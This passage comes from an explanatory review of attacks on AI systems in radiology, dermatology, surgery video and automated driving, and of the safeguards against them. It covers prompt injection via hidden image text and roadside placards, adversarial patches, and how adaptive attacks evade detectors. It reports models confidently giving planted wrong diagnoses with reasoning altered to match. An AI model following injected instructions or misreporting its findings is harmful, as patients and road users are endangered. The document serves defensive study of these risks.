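The skin results are the most extreme, partly because the researchers assumed an attacker who already knew the diagnosis and always planted the opposite one. The models were also weak to begin with. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas without any manipulation. With the visible report on the MRI studies, all ten models called every healthy brain abnormal.

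These studies give little evidence that a reviewer could recognise a manipulated answer by its style. Under attack, the skin models were as confident as before, and their other answers, such as the patient's sex or the site of the lesion, hardly changed. Their diagnoses also became more consistent, so repeating a query would have made the wrong answer look more reliable. A model changed its diagnosis between repeated queries in 15% to 25% of cases on the original images, but in at most 2% under attack.

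A model's reasoning may not help a reviewer catch the error. Zhang and colleagues had models describe the colour, flow, source and amount of blood in a video before deciding whether there was bleeding. A false "no bleeding" message made these descriptions less accurate, as well as the final answer. GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy in describing the flow of blood fell from 73% to 37%. A surgeon who checked the explanation would often have found that it agreed with the false conclusion.

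All four studies discuss human oversight, but none tested a clinician as the safeguard. Clusmann and colleagues want people to double-check critical decisions, and Akbasli and colleagues call for enforced human verification. Zhang and colleagues, however, argue that watching the video display is not a sufficient safeguard, because a surgical team could easily overlook messages styled to look like readings from surgical equipment. Such messages cut GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy on bleeding from 80% to 50%.

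A surgeon who overlooks the message can still see the blood on the same screen. The danger is greater when the surgeon wants the model to catch something that people miss, such as a small polyp or a piece of gauze left in the abdomen. It is greater still if the clinician trusts the model over their own reading, as many physicians did in the experiment with a covertly hostile assistant. Someone who uploads a photograph of a mole to a public chatbot has no reviewer.

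Defences inside the models have worked only in part. Clusmann and colleagues added instructions to behave ethically and used a second copy of the model to check for malicious content. Neither measure worked for three of the four models, though the ethical instructions reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. Akbasli and colleagues used protective prompts against the hidden text, but the models still wrongly reported a tumour in a median of 67% of healthy brains. Zhang and colleagues recommend software that searches images for text before they reach the model. This does not depend on the model's judgement, but it would also need to cover metadata and allow for the labels and measurements that many medical images legitimately contain.

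### Comparing with earlier scans

A reviewer can compare a new scan with an earlier one from the same patient. This can expose an image of the wrong person, because the bone shapes and old injuries won't match, and it can reveal that a tumour seen last year has disappeared without treatment. It is less helpful for detecting an added tumour, since a real one may also be missing from the earlier scan. It can't reveal that a cancer was erased from the new image if the cancer appeared after the earlier scan. If someone adds disease to their own healthy X-ray, the anatomy still matches, so the image may pass the comparison.

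In a related test, Wang and colleagues returned to the fakes built on real X-rays. They showed each radiologist the ones that radiologist had missed, each beside a genuine X-ray with the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake 79.1% of the time for one generator and 84.4% for the other. They knew that one image in each pair was synthetic, so guessing would have given 50%. The result supports keeping reference images for training and for examining suspicious cases. But the genuine X-ray came from a different patient, so the test doesn't measure how well a comparison with the patient's own scans would work.

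Comparing a scan with an earlier one helps only if the earlier one is genuine. Hospitals usually keep old and new scans in the same archive, and an intruder who can alter one may be able to alter the other. Mirsky and colleagues also found that an attacker could simulate a tumour's growth from one scan to the next, which doctors look for as a sign of cancer. A copy of the earlier scan held by another hospital or by the patient is better evidence.

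### Repeating the scan

A repeat scan can show what is in the patient's body now if it reaches the reviewer by a route the attacker doesn't control. The device that Mirsky and colleagues attached to a hospital's scanner could also have intercepted a second scan from the same machine. Viewing the images on the scanner's own console is safer, as is using another scanner on a separate network.

A different test can also show whether a tumour on a scan is real. If the tumour was added to the image, a biopsy should find no cancer, although the patient will have had an unnecessary procedure. Other imaging may be less conclusive, because some real lesions show up on only one kind of scan.

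Two scans of the same patient can differ even if no one has tampered with them, because some shadows on the lung clear up and patients lie differently from one scan to the next. Repeating a scan also takes time and, with CT, exposes the patient to more radiation, so a hospital can't do it for every vague suspicion.

Repeat scans are much better at exposing an added tumour than a removed one, because doctors usually repeat a scan after finding something. If an attacker removes a tumour from the images, the patient receives a normal result and is unlikely to be scanned again unless symptoms or another test contradict it, or a random audit selects the case.

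### Signing images at capture

A digital signature can protect against added or removed findings without anyone having to notice the change. The scanner computes a hash, a short string of data that changes if any part of the image changes. It then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature, which it stores in the file. When a radiologist opens the image, the viewing software recomputes the hash and uses the scanner's public key to check it against the signature, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed.

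Checking a file's digital signature largely avoids the problem of false alarms when tampering is rare, because an untouched file passes every time. The remaining false alarms come from legitimate changes, such as compressing an image, cropping it or removing the patient's name. A hospital can reduce them by keeping the signed original and having its software sign each processed copy.

DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, allowed digital signatures in 2019. Some suppliers offered them, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any in use. One supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that its hospitals did not even encrypt scans on their internal networks. RSNA's 2026 release still listed signatures linked to the technologist who takes the image among the recommended solutions to synthetic X-rays, which suggests that they are not yet routine.

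A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed the signed parts since, but not that the image belongs to the right patient or that the diagnosis is correct. The protection also depends on where the signing happens. An archive that signs images on arrival will sign a scan that someone altered on the way from the scanner. An attacker who steals the key can also sign a forgery.

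With prompt injection, the file may also change after the radiologist's software has checked it. Clusmann and colleagues describe how a malicious browser extension could alter what a hospital sends to an outside model. The signature therefore needs checking again immediately before the model reads the image, and it has to cover the metadata as well as the pixels. Many images come from outside providers, sometimes on a disc, and may have no signature.

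A watermark is a faint signal hidden in the image. Tampering disturbs the signal, which can reveal where the image was changed, whereas an ordinary signature shows only that the file has changed. But the watermark adds noise to an image that doctors use for diagnosis. Wang and colleagues also recommend logging each transfer, which can help investigators find out when a file changed, provided the intruder couldn't edit the logs too.

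A radiologist can't determine what the original image showed from a failed signature or a damaged watermark. The hospital needs the untouched image for that, and the scanner may still have a copy if someone asks for it before the scanner overwrites its storage.

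## Supervising automated driving

A driver who doubts the car has a few seconds at most to respond, while a radiologist can usually ask for another scan. Unlike the radiologist, though, the driver can see the real scene directly, without relying on the car's cameras. An altered stop sign still looks like a stop sign through the windscreen, so an attentive driver will nearly always know what the car ought to do. Preventing a crash also depends on whether the driver expects the car to get it wrong and how quickly the car acts on its mistake.

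### What the driver has to do

At Level 2, the driver has to notice a problem, work out what the car is about to do and take over without a prompt. At Level 3, the system asks the driver to take over, but only if it detects a problem it can't handle, such as a blocked camera. A Level 3 driver may be reading a book, as the rules allow, when the car misreads an altered stop sign and runs it. Human supervision therefore gives less protection against this kind of attack at Level 3 than at Level 2.

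### What remote staff can do

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the remote staff for its robotaxis answer specific questions from the driving software and do not continuously monitor any vehicle. The software can use or reject their answers. About 70 staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

The median one-way delay between a car and Waymo's remote centres is 150 milliseconds for centres in the US and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A question and its answer therefore take roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to transmit, during which a car at 30 mph travels 4 to 7 metres. The person answering probably needs much longer than the transmission takes to look at the scene and decide.

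*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), compiles answers from seven US operators. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote advice. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

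Most remote staff can't drive the car, but Tesla told the senator's office that its staff can take control and drive at up to 10 mph. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some of Waymo's US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but had never done so outside training. These powers help staff move a stranded car but don't help them brake one that is about to run a stop sign.

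In collisions involving automated cars, the software usually does the driving beforehand and people respond afterwards. This happened in Santa Monica, where a Waymo car driven entirely by software was travelling at 17 mph when it braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, records that a remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

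Staff can also get the answer wrong when there is time to think. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the agent answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The incident involved no manipulation, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. But the car had stopped safely, and it started moving again because of the agent's answer. All seven operators had assured the senator's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

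The senator's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had contributed, because half of Waymo's remote staff work abroad and need only a local licence. The agent was in Michigan, however, which makes both problems less likely.

Remote assistance can therefore help with an altered sign only if the alteration makes the car uncertain enough to stop and request help. The person then sees a legible stop sign and can tell the car. If the car confidently misreads the sign, it doesn't request help, and nobody is watching to correct it.

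### Seeing an altered sign and expecting the car to misread it

A driver in the car can see the sign without being asked about it, but has to realise that the car may read it differently. Three surveys have tested whether people realise this.

In *Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems* (Garcia, Mishler and colleagues, 2022), participants judged one maliciously altered stop sign. They correctly expected it to be harder for AI to recognise than a normal sign, but still overestimated how well AI would do. People who knew more about AI tended to trust it more, so general knowledge of AI may not make drivers more watchful.

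Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of signs in *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*. They took two pictures of each of 11 road signs and made three altered versions of every picture: one with an almost invisible perturbation, one with a visible physical attack, and one with its pixels scrambled until neither a person nor a machine should recognise it. Including the originals, that gave 88 images. The 166 people in the final analysis rated each image on a 7-point scale for whether they thought it showed the named sign, and again for whether "current AI technology" would classify it correctly.

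| Version of the sign | Average rating, own and AI combined | Expected result for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.16 | Correct |
| Nearly invisible perturbation | 6.16 | Wrong |
| Visible physical attack | 6.15 | Wrong |
| Scrambled pixels | 2.54 | Wrong |

The averages combine people's ratings of themselves and of the AI, so they don't measure exactly how much people trusted the AI on attacked signs. But people rated the AI only slightly below themselves overall (5.18 versus 5.33), and this gap did not vary significantly with the type of attack. The participants apparently assumed that if they could read a sign, the AI could too.

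Participants also gave both themselves and the AI higher ratings on signs they considered important for safety. The researchers point out that image-recognition software processes all signs the same way. A driver who assumes that the car takes special care with stop signs will be least watchful at those signs, even though misreading them is most dangerous.

The survey didn't ask whether people had noticed the alterations, so a high rating could come from someone who saw the stickers and thought them harmless or from someone who saw nothing odd. The scrambled images may also have made the attacked ones look better by comparison, which could explain why people didn't adjust for the visible attack here but did in the 2022 study.

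The researchers' benchmark is also debatable because it assumes, based on earlier work with particular models, that AI would fail on every attacked sign. The tests of commercial cars described earlier found that such attacks succeed much less often on the road than in the laboratory, so someone who expected a production car to read the sign would often be right. The surveys show that people don't understand this weakness, but they don't measure how far people overestimate the cars they drive.

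### What "unaware" means in the 2023 survey

*Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and Xiong, 2023) surveyed 100 US car owners about an altered stop sign and a road with a dirty-looking patch designed to mislead lane detection. According to the abstract, participants "did not seem to be aware of the attacks", but according to the results section, they could tell the altered images from the normal ones and rated the altered ones clearly lower.

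The participants saw that the altered sign and the dirty road looked different, but they did not realize what the mark on the road would do to the car. They still rated the AI's chances above the midpoint of the scale, and after watching a video of an attack, they did not believe that someone had caused the incident on purpose.

The dirty road patch misled people more than the altered stop sign did. With clean images, people trusted AI less than a human driver in both scenes. With altered images, they trusted AI less only in the stop sign scene. Their comments suggest that the patch didn't seem suspicious, as several people who watched the car swerve into an oncoming truck thought it had slid on ice or a wet spot. Drivers routinely cross stained and repaired roads without trouble, so a dirty patch gives them no reason to expect danger.

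Viewers learned even less from the stop-sign video. The simulated car failed to recognise the sign and overshot it, but 54 of the 57 viewers described the car as stopping there. Only three mentioned that the sign had been tampered with, and 25 seemed not to understand why a driver would need to take over. The size and angle of the sign in the video may have hidden the alteration, and viewers may not have seen the overshoot as a fault because drivers so often roll past stop lines. The result still matters for supervision, because drivers can't correct an error they don't recognise as it happens.

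### From noticing to taking over

In *Avara*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put people in a simulated car that they could take over, rather than surveying them about what they thought a car would do. Avara is a virtual-reality system with an eye tracker, and a hand controller replaces the steering wheel and pedals. Participants rode at 30 mph through three junctions, with a normal stop sign at the first, a dirty one at the second and an altered one at the third. The car stopped by itself at the first two but not at the third.

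In the first round, 37 participants (42%) took over at the altered sign. The researchers then explained adversarial attacks, showed examples that differed from the signs in the test, and repeated the drive. This time 57 (64%) took over. The share who correctly identified where the car had behaved oddly rose from 64% to 84%.

Some of that improvement may have come from experience rather than the lesson. Most participants had not taken over in the first round, so they had already been in the car when it ran the third sign, and the signs came in the same order again. In a pilot study, the altered sign had come second, and people became so cautious after the car failed to stop that the researchers moved that sign to the end. A control group that repeated the drive without the lesson would have shown how much of the improvement came from experience alone.

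The drivers may also have been reacting to the car rather than the sign. They took over more often at the altered sign than at the dirty one, but the car braked only for the dirty one. A participant who noticed nothing unusual about the altered sign could still have seen that the car wasn't slowing down. What prompted the takeover matters for safety only because a driver who waits for the car to fail has less time to respond.

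The results for individual attacks show more clearly that noticing an attack differs from acting on it. SLAP, an attack that projects light onto the sign, drew some of the longest looks and highest ratings for abnormality, but only 52% of the people who encountered it took over driving. A fake shadow drew less attention, yet 81% took over. One person saw "a big black hole" and guessed that the sign was broken, while another slowed down to get a better look. A third noticed the faintest shadow but thought it was normal. Both percentages are higher than the 42% for the first round as a whole, so they probably come from a different selection of the data, and the order of the attacks is more informative than the exact figures.

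There are other reasons for caution. The paper mentions 60 participants in one place and 89 in another. There were no other cars or pedestrians, so the drivers had little else to look at. One participant, who said they could never fully trust an automated vehicle, took over at every junction, and the researchers treated that person's data as an outlier. Taking over at every junction would be the surest defence against an altered stop sign, but it would leave little reason to automate the driving.

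The surveys and Avara refer to Level 3, but no car in them requested a takeover, so participants had to decide for themselves when to step in, as at Level 2. A real Level 3 driver who was looking elsewhere would presumably do worse.

### How much time a driver has

A car at 65 mph covers 29 metres a second. A common figure for a driver's reaction time to a hazard is 2.5 seconds, made up of 1.75 seconds to perceive it and 0.75 seconds to move. The car travels 73 metres in that time.

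Road patches that mislead lane detection act much faster. *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reported that a patch could make a car leave its lane within 1.3 seconds. Later that year, *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) tested an improved patch on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, using 80 scenarios from recorded drives. The patch succeeded in at least 97.5% of them, and the car left its lane in about 0.9 seconds on average.

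The attack works by accumulating small steering errors. OpenPilot limits how far the steering can turn at each step, so one misread camera frame moves the car sideways by less than a millimetre. The patch therefore has to keep misleading the system as the car moves across it, even though each small turn changes what the camera sees next. On a motorway, a sideways shift of 0.735 metres is enough to take the car over the lane line.

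The table converts the times from several studies into distances at 65 mph, although some of the tests took place at lower speeds.

| Interval | Time | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning to impact, in tests with a real car | 0.46 s | 13 m |
| Patch takes effect to lane departure, 2020 average | 0.9 s | 26 m |
| The same, with a patch that covered less of the road | 1.63 s | 47 m |
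| Driver's reaction to a hazard | 2.5 s | 73 m |
| Start of a cyberattack to the warning, in a simulator study | 5 s | 145 m |

A handbook for commercial drivers puts reaction time at 2.5 seconds, and even the slowest patch leaves a driver almost a second less than that. The fastest leaves 0.9 seconds. Moving the hands to the wheel takes 0.75 seconds, so the driver has 0.15 seconds to realise what is happening. The 2.5-second figure does not come from tests with these patches. A driver already holding the wheel might feel it turn and resist sooner, but would still have to be extremely quick.

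Drivers could instead take over before the car reaches the patch. In *WIP*, a 2021 work-in-progress paper, Sato, Shen and colleagues tested whether people would. They asked 100 people to imagine riding with automated lane centring, showed them pictures of the road ahead at intervals, and asked whether they would take over. At 2.5 seconds or more before lane departure, fewer than 20% said yes, even for the most conspicuous version of the patch. For the two subtler versions, the share was below 15%, about the same as for a harmless repair.

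These participants had all said they would leave the system on when the road was clean, so they may have been more trusting than most drivers. The researchers chose them because drivers who don't use lane centring are not at risk from an attack on it. The researchers also expect fewer takeovers in practice, since a patch on a motorway is harder to see from a distance.

Other safety features did not make up for the lack of time. Sato and colleagues installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it at about 28 mph past cardboard boxes placed just outside the lane. They fed the effects of a simulated patch into the software instead of laying a real one on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials. The lane-departure warning never sounded because it relied on the same lane detection that the attack had manipulated. The collision warning sounded in five trials, on average less than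 half a second before impact, and automatic braking never activated.

The researchers suggest that the Camry's braking system waits until a crash is almost certain so that it doesn't stop suddenly for no reason. This is the false-alarm problem from the first section, because a car that braked for every possible obstacle would cause crashes of its own. The figures come from a 2019 car and a 2020 version of one driver-assistance system, so they don't measure what current cars do, but the limits on human reaction have not changed.

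### Why a stop sign is different

An altered stop sign gives the driver more time, provided they don't wait for the car to brake. A car that normally brakes at a gentle 3 metres per second squared from 30 mph starts to slow about 30 metres before the line. A driver who waits until that point, then takes 2.5 seconds to notice that the car isn't braking and react, has travelled 34 metres and passed the line. One who reacts in a single second has just over 16 metres left and can stop by braking firmly.

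The simulated car in Avara left drivers less time to intervene. It braked at up to 10 metres per second squared, which would stop it from 30 mph in about 9 metres. If it used the full rate, it started braking so late that a driver who waited to see whether it would brake could not stop at the line. Drivers can therefore catch a failure to brake more easily when the car normally slows early and gently.

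A misread speed limit is even easier to correct. If a car mistakes a 30 mph sign for a higher limit and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, it gains about 17 mph in the 2.5 seconds before the driver reacts. That is dangerous near a school, but on an open road the driver can slow down again.

All these figures are for a driver who is looking at the road. A two-second glance at a phone adds 58 metres at 65 mph, which is more than the car travels between reaching any of the patches and leaving its lane. Automation that nearly always works gives the driver little to do and few reminders of why watching matters, and the surveys suggest that many drivers would not expect this kind of failure. A safety case for Level 2 should therefore not assume that the driver always reacts in 2.5 seconds.

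### Training, warnings and explanations

If drivers don't expect attacks, carmakers could train them or have the car warn them. Parker, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, tried both with 32 people aged 18 to 26 in a driving simulator. Some got about ten minutes of training, some got dashboard warnings, some got both and some got neither. They drove manually and then experienced three staged attacks: a false siren, false warning lights and a car that changed lanes by itself. None of the attacks involved an altered sign or road.

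Drivers with training had about 6.6 times the control group's odds of pulling over, and those who received both training and warnings had about 52 times the control group's odds. These estimates are very rough because each group had eight drivers. The study's standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 2 to 24 for training alone and 6 to 475 for the combination. Warnings alone attracted drivers' attention but did not make them significantly more likely to pull over.

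The warnings also came about five seconds after each attack began. That may be soon enough for a false siren, but a car attacked with a road patch would have left its lane more than four seconds before the warning.

Trained drivers pulled over in all three situations, including those that posed little danger. The experiment included no ordinary faults, so it can't show how often trained drivers would stop unnecessarily. A real warning light nearly always has a cause other than an attack, and stopping on a motorway carries its own risks. The drivers had also been trained only minutes earlier, whereas a real driver might first face an attack years after training, if ever.

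In the 2023 survey, 34 of the 43 drivers who watched the road-patch video wanted an alert, and 20 wanted the car to explain its decisions. Many imagined a message saying that the car could not detect the lane. But a successful attack can't trigger that message, because the software still registers the lane as correctly detected.

Some of those who watched the stop-sign video made a more practical suggestion, that the car announce each stop sign it recognised. The driver could then see a sign ahead, notice that the display showed nothing and start braking before the car was due to slow down. Such a display could help even when the car can't detect its own error, but the driver has to notice a missing message, which is harder than noticing an alarm. The display also has to appear early enough for the driver to react.

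Li, Gao and colleagues tested explanations for drivers in a Level 3 driving simulator (*Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, 2025). They varied the type of attack, the reliability of the car and whether drivers received an explanation. Their preliminary results suggest that the benefit of an explanation depended on the type of attack. This is consistent with the time drivers have to react, since an explanation can help a driver approaching a stop sign but would come too late on a road patch. The results are not yet enough evidence for choosing a particular display.

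### Misleading text on signs

The printed signs mentioned in the first section are a threat to driving systems that use vision-language models. Older systems that recognise only a fixed set of signs and lane markings cannot follow a written sentence.

A driver can read the same words and will probably find them strange, but that may not be enough to make them take over, as the light projected onto Avara's stop signs showed. A driver who sees a home-made placard with an instruction to proceed is likely to take it for a prank or a protest. To see a reason to intervene, they have to know that the car might obey it. Whether there is time to intervene then depends on what the text makes the car do, since a driver can cancel a wrong turn at walking pace but not a sudden swerve at speed.

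In a robotaxi, no one outside the car reads the placard unless the software requests help. If it does, a remote agent should see the whole scene, not just a question about it. The agent in Austin had to answer a narrow yes-or-no question, and software that has already processed a false instruction as valid may send the wrong question.

### Which attacks a driver can correct

The entries below follow from the studies and the time budget. They assume that the driver can see the road clearly and that the car lets the driver override it immediately.

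| Attack | Attentive driver at Level 2 | Driver looking away at Level 3 | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign altered so that the car ignores it | Can correct it by braking early, without waiting for the car | Can't correct it without a request | Vehicle must handle it |
| Speed limit misread as higher | Can usually correct it | May notice the acceleration, but late | Vehicle must handle it |
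| Road patch that steers the car out of its lane | Can't correct it, except by taking over before the patch | Can't correct it | Vehicle must handle it |
| Written instruction that the car obeys | Can correct a slow manoeuvre, but not a sudden one | Can't correct it without a request | Vehicle must handle it, unless it stops and asks |
| Any attack that makes the car uncertain | Can correct it if there is time | Can correct it if the request comes early enough | Remote staff can help once the car has stopped |

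When the vehicle is the only safeguard against an attack, it needs a source of information that the attacker hasn't altered. Sato and colleagues propose comparing the lanes the camera detects with a detailed map. If a patch made a straight road appear to bend left, the detected lane would conflict with the map. Roadworks or an outdated map can also cause a mismatch, so this check would produce false alarms too. They also suggest software that spots suspicious patterns on the road and warns the driver. To be useful, the warning has to come at least 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane. At 65 mph, the car is then still more than 40 metres short of the point where the patch takes effect.

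## Choosing an automated detector and setting its threshold

A detector flags an input when its score passes a threshold. The scoring method determines which manipulations the detector can catch, and the threshold determines how many genuine inputs it wrongly flags. Most of the methods below look for perturbations.

### How detectors score an input

The simplest score uses the model's confidence. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the detector flags an input if the highest probability is unusually low. This takes almost no computation, but it fails when a perturbation makes the model confidently wrong. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, measured this method's AUC, the chance that a random manipulated input gets a more suspicious score than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 50%. The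 AUC ranged from 58% to almost 100%, and the same attack produced both extremes on different models and image collections.

Other detectors use the model's activations, the numbers that its internal layers produce as it processes an image. The developer records the activations for many genuine images and calculates their average, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how they vary together. A new image with activations a gets the score (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ), the squared Mahalanobis distance. An unusual value adds more to the score if that activation hardly varies among genuine images. *GeoDetect* (2026) applies distance measures of this kind to models that combine images and text, and reports that the detector still works against attackers who know about it. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked similar measures directly, detection was weaker, with average AUCs of 65% to 75%.

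A detector can also add random noise to the image and check whether the model's output changes. An adversarial perturbation is finely tuned to the model, so a little noise may disrupt it and restore the correct output, while the output for a natural image usually stays the same. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) describes an early version of this test, in which noise shifted the model's response to perturbed images in a characteristic direction but its response to natural images in no particular direction.

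Finally, a second model can check the first. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small network to a classifier and trained the network to tell genuine images from perturbed ones, using equal numbers of each. They suggested that when the detector flags an input, the system could switch off autonomous operation and call for a human, which is still the basic idea behind combining detectors with reviewers.

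The second model can also be a group of models. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates varied copies of a car's object-recognition model and uses disagreement between them to tell a stop sign hidden by an attack from an ordinary false detection. The copies change with every camera frame, so an attacker can't tailor a sticker to the models in use. But running ten copies on a vehicle computer cut the processing speed from 66.9 frames a second to 5.4. At 30 mph, that is one frame every 2.5 metres instead of every 20 centimetres. AdROD therefore has a second mode that starts the copies only when an object the car was tracking suddenly disappears. This presumably doesn't help with a sign that the car never recognised.

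Fabricated images need a different kind of detector, because the model may read them correctly. Some of these detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. An image generator's autoencoder usually rebuilds the generator's own images more accurately than real photographs, so a small reconstruction error suggests a fake. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) showed in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* that small perturbations could increase this error and make fakes pass as real. The same perturbed images worked against all three detectors they tested. The tests used everyday pictures, but a hospital worried about synthetic X-rays should expect a similar weakness in detectors that work this way.

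### A noise test for radiology

The radiology check described in the first section, from *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, is a noise test for models that choose between "healthy" and "diseased". It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the image and record its output, from 0 (healthy) to 1 (diseased).
2. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 8 steps on the 255-step scale, and run the model again. Do this eight times and take the median.
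3. Calculate the difference between the original output and the median.
4. Flag the image if the difference exceeds the threshold, θ = 2 × std(t), where t stands for the differences that noise causes in genuine images.

Suppose that these differences have a standard deviation of 0.06 for a hospital's genuine X-rays, so the threshold is 0.12. An attacker perturbs an X-ray showing pneumonia, and the model's output is 0.10. With noise, the median output is 0.85. The difference of 0.75 is well above the threshold, so the software flags the X-ray. A genuine X-ray whose output changes from 0.96 to 0.93 passes. These numbers are invented, but they show another advantage of the test. The output with noise suggests what the model's output would have been without the attack.

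The researchers tested three models on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina, using four standard attacks. On average, the test caught 94.8% of the perturbed images and flagged 3.0% of the genuine ones. The detection rate ranged from 81.7% to 99.8%, depending on the model, images and attack. Three of the attacks changed pixels by at most about 2.5/255, so the test could catch perturbations that a reviewer would miss.

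The average leaves out images the model had misread before the attack and images on which the attack failed. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable because they do little harm. But a hospital doesn't know which images its model misreads, so it can't leave those out. For one model, the researchers also reported results for all 624 chest X-rays in the test set. The test caught 86.1% of these after an attack, compared with an average of 99.1% for the selected images.

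The 98.0% result depended on keeping only the 429 X-rays for which the model's original output was close to the correct answer. A hospital couldn't select X-rays this way, since it would need to know the diagnosis already. The best noise level ranged from 0.02 to 0.05 depending on the model and images, but was 0.01 for one attack. A hospital has to choose a level without knowing which attack it will face.

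The researchers acknowledge that the test is weaker against patches, which a small amount of noise hardly affects, but argue that people would easily see a patch on a scan. They also refer to "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", meaning one aimed at both the model and the detector. They argue that noise destroys information, making it hard to design a perturbation that survives. They did not report trying to design such an attack.

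The method's history gives good reason to doubt this claim. The 2019 noise test caught 99% of perturbed images at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) then designed perturbations to evade that test, which caught at most 2.2% of them, even at a 5% false-alarm rate. The radiology test differs in its details and may hold up better, but only an adaptive attack can show whether it does. Such attacks are feasible, since *Dual-Domain Adaptive Input Perturbation Sensitivity for Adversarial Example Detection* ran them against its own recent detector, which also disturbs its inputs.

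### A verifier tested by its own developers

In *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far report attacking their own detector. The detector keeps the original classifier and adds a verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on images perturbed to fool both models. If the classifier answers "ship", the score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to "ship". The detector flags the image if the score is too high.

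The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. The attacker knew both models and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the verifier caught 38.8% of the attacks that had fooled the classifier. With the finished system's thresholds, which vary by answer, 57.2% got through.

The verifier did much worse against an attack that limited the total change across all pixels instead of the largest change to any one pixel. On CIFAR-10, 95.6% of these attacks evaded the verifier. It had not trained on this type of attack, but the attack could also change the image more. The limit on the total, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the changes, was 3.0, while changing all 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a total of only about 1.7. On STL-10, a collection of larger photographs, the same limit is tighter relative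 to the size of the image, and only 37.6% of the attacks evaded the verifier.

These weaker results are not directly comparable with the radiology test's 94.8%. The verifier was tested on small everyday photographs with ten possible answers, against larger perturbations and an attacker who knew about it, while the radiology test used medical images with two possible answers and attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. These figures therefore don't show which detector would protect a hospital better.

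Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked older detectors in the same way, which allows a fairer comparison. More than 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 got past the confidence score, and all of them got past a simplified Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 0.55%, so it nearly always scored manipulated images as more normal than genuine ones. Most of the verifier's advantage came from training against attacks aimed at it, and without that training 99.8% of attacks got through.

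### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

An attacker designs a fixed attack without considering the detector. The attack searches for a perturbation that changes the model's answer and stops when it finds one. That perturbation may also cause unusual activations or be sensitive to noise, because the attacker had no reason to avoid these side effects. Many different perturbations can fool the same model, so an attacker who knows what the detector measures can look for one without these signs. A high score against fixed attacks therefore does not show that the detector would catch other attacks, which may not leave the same signs.

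Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, tested five published defences. They first reproduced each defence's performance against its original attack, then designed new attacks with the same limit on perturbation size. Two of the defences, MGM and GMM, use detectors that measure how far activations are from normal, while the other three are meant to make the model harder to fool.

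| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGM, distance from normal activations | Chest X-rays | 90.4% | 4% |
| GMM, separate distances for each diagnosis, plus a hardened model | Chest X-rays | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| The same GMM method | Retinal scans | 52.1% | 14.1% |
| Average of several models | Lung CT images | 80.4% | 0% |
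| Model with built-in noise removal | Chest X-rays | 43.2% | 3% |
| Model with extra layers meant to resist attacks | Chest X-rays | 50% | 22.9% |

The defences are now several years old, and the researchers had to use different underlying models for two of them. The results are still a reason not to rely on fixed attacks when testing a detector, because the MGM detector had looked so good in its original test. Levy and colleagues recommend securing the hospital's image network and using digital signatures instead of relying on detectors.

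Newer detectors show smaller drops, at least in tests by their own developers. Vashagh and Razavi-Far built a vision-language detector in October 2026. With one of the models they tested, it had an AUC of about 99% to 100% against three fixed attacks on CIFAR-10. When the attacks also targeted the detector, the average AUC was 79.3%.

How much this matters in practice depends on what the attacker knows. Metzen and colleagues point out that a detector's output is normally for internal use, so an attacker may have less access to it than to the model's predictions. However, Levy and colleagues argue that an attacker can often buy a medical AI product and extract its model. If the product includes the detector, the attacker may be able to extract that too. Testing a detector against fixed attacks gives some indication of how it would handle an attacker with a ready-made tool, but adaptive attacks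 better represent one who has studied the product.

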